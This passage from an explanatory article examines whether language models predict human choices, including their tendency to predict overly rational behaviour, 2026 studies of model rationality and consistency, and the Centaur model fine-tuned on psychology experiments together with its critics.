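| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they predicted that people would nearly always take the option with the higher expected value. Reasoning made the predictions correlate better with people's choices, but it also increased the average squared error for three of the four models that the researchers tested both ways. This is probably because the models gave the same answer every time they reasoned. If 70 people in 100 take the certain 5 dollars, a model that always gives one answer has to predict that either all 100 or none will. Such certainty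 would lead to a high log loss, so a model that predicted people's choices this way during pre-training would do badly.

Asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational predictions, and these were closer to what people did.

People also overestimate how rationally others choose. In an older experiment, participants saw 47 choices, such as someone taking one sweet over two others, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. Their rankings almost perfectly matched the ones they should have given if the chooser were rational. When GPT-4o reasoned before ranking the choices, its rankings correlated 0.97 with theirs. A model could have acquired the assumption of rationality from text, because much of what people write about others' behaviour reflects how they expect people to act. It would then be modeling the writers accurately but the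 people they write about poorly. The study by Liu and colleagues can't confirm this explanation, since all five models were post-trained. It also didn't ask people to predict others' choices between the same gambles, so it can't show whether the models were worse at this than people are.

### Results from newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly find that reasoning still moves models away from human error. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models from several families fit expected-utility theory, a standard account of rational choice, better with reasoning switched on. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences, but that advanced large models often gave the rational answer on questions about beliefs, such as judging what the evidence supports.

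*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had several models answer as particular survey participants and looked for 16 effects seen in the real sample, many of them well-known biases. Gemma-4-31B reproduced five and DeepSeek V4-Flash eleven. One task tested for probability matching, the habit of guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. Every model chose the best strategy, which is to always guess the most likely outcome, while only 30 per cent of the people did.

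Models can also be too consistent. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) repeated an experiment on which jobs people accept, including a choice about working from home. The share of people choosing an option changes smoothly as the terms change, but the language models switched abruptly once one option became better. They also didn't make the careless choices that inattentive people make.

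A model may even show a human bias but arrive at it through a different process than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT 5.4, choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. A sentence before the choice presented the purchase as either a treat or a routine errand. According to the theory they were testing, a shopper who thinks of jam as a treat gives more weight to quality and less to price, and so picks the expensive jar.

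The models picked the premium product more than twice as often after the treat sentences. Sun and colleagues then varied the price and the quality separately to see which now mattered more to the choice. Two models, including GPT 5.4, didn't provide the probabilities this required. For the other ten, only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both expected changes, and 12 per cent showed the reverse of both. Making the right choices for apparently different reasons would be the weak form of grade 3 in shopping. They acknowledge that how far the models differ from people here depends on whether the theory describes people correctly.

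None of these studies repeated Liu and colleagues' task of predicting other people's gambles, so they don't show how a current model would do on it. They do make it unlikely that greater ability alone removes the problem.

### Centaur

If models make too few mistakes when only given instructions, another approach is to train them on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The training text describes each task and what the participant did. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing models of cognition did, and the paper reports that it also generalized to new cover stories and modified tasks.

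Some of this success is in reproducing human errors. In the "two-step task", each first choice usually leads to one of two places but occasionally to the other, and a reward may follow. A good planner considers whether the place was reached by the usual route or the rare one, but many people just repeat whatever choice was last rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), though written to put Centaur's performance in perspective, reports that when Centaur played the task itself, its runs fell into the same groups as people: some planned, some repeated rewarded choices, and some did a mixture of both.

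The critics doubt that such a fit reveals how people think. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step toward a model of behaviour "sans cognition" and note that its developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim on publication. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It values the data set but questions the conclusions drawn from the fit. Both the commentary and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* make arguments about explanation, and even if they are right, a network could still predict people's mistakes very well.

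Researchers at Zhejiang University tested Centaur by replacing the task descriptions with the instruction "Please choose option A". Someone who read it would choose A every time, but SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability to Think Like Humans?* reports that Centaur did not. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a network memorizes patterns in its training data that don't carry over to new cases. The instruction is unlike anything in an ordinary experiment, so the failure doesn't prove that Centaur ignores the task descriptions it was trained on, but it is evidence against the claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words.

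The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* says that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a reposted news article, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

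The result on memory shows a model failing to make a weaker reasoner's mistakes, and the network's design suggests why this failure is hard to avoid. A transformer can reread every earlier digit in its input, so it will repeat a long list correctly unless training has taught it when a person would have forgotten. Ordinary text contains few examples of such forgetting, because people who write down a long number usually copy it from somewhere.
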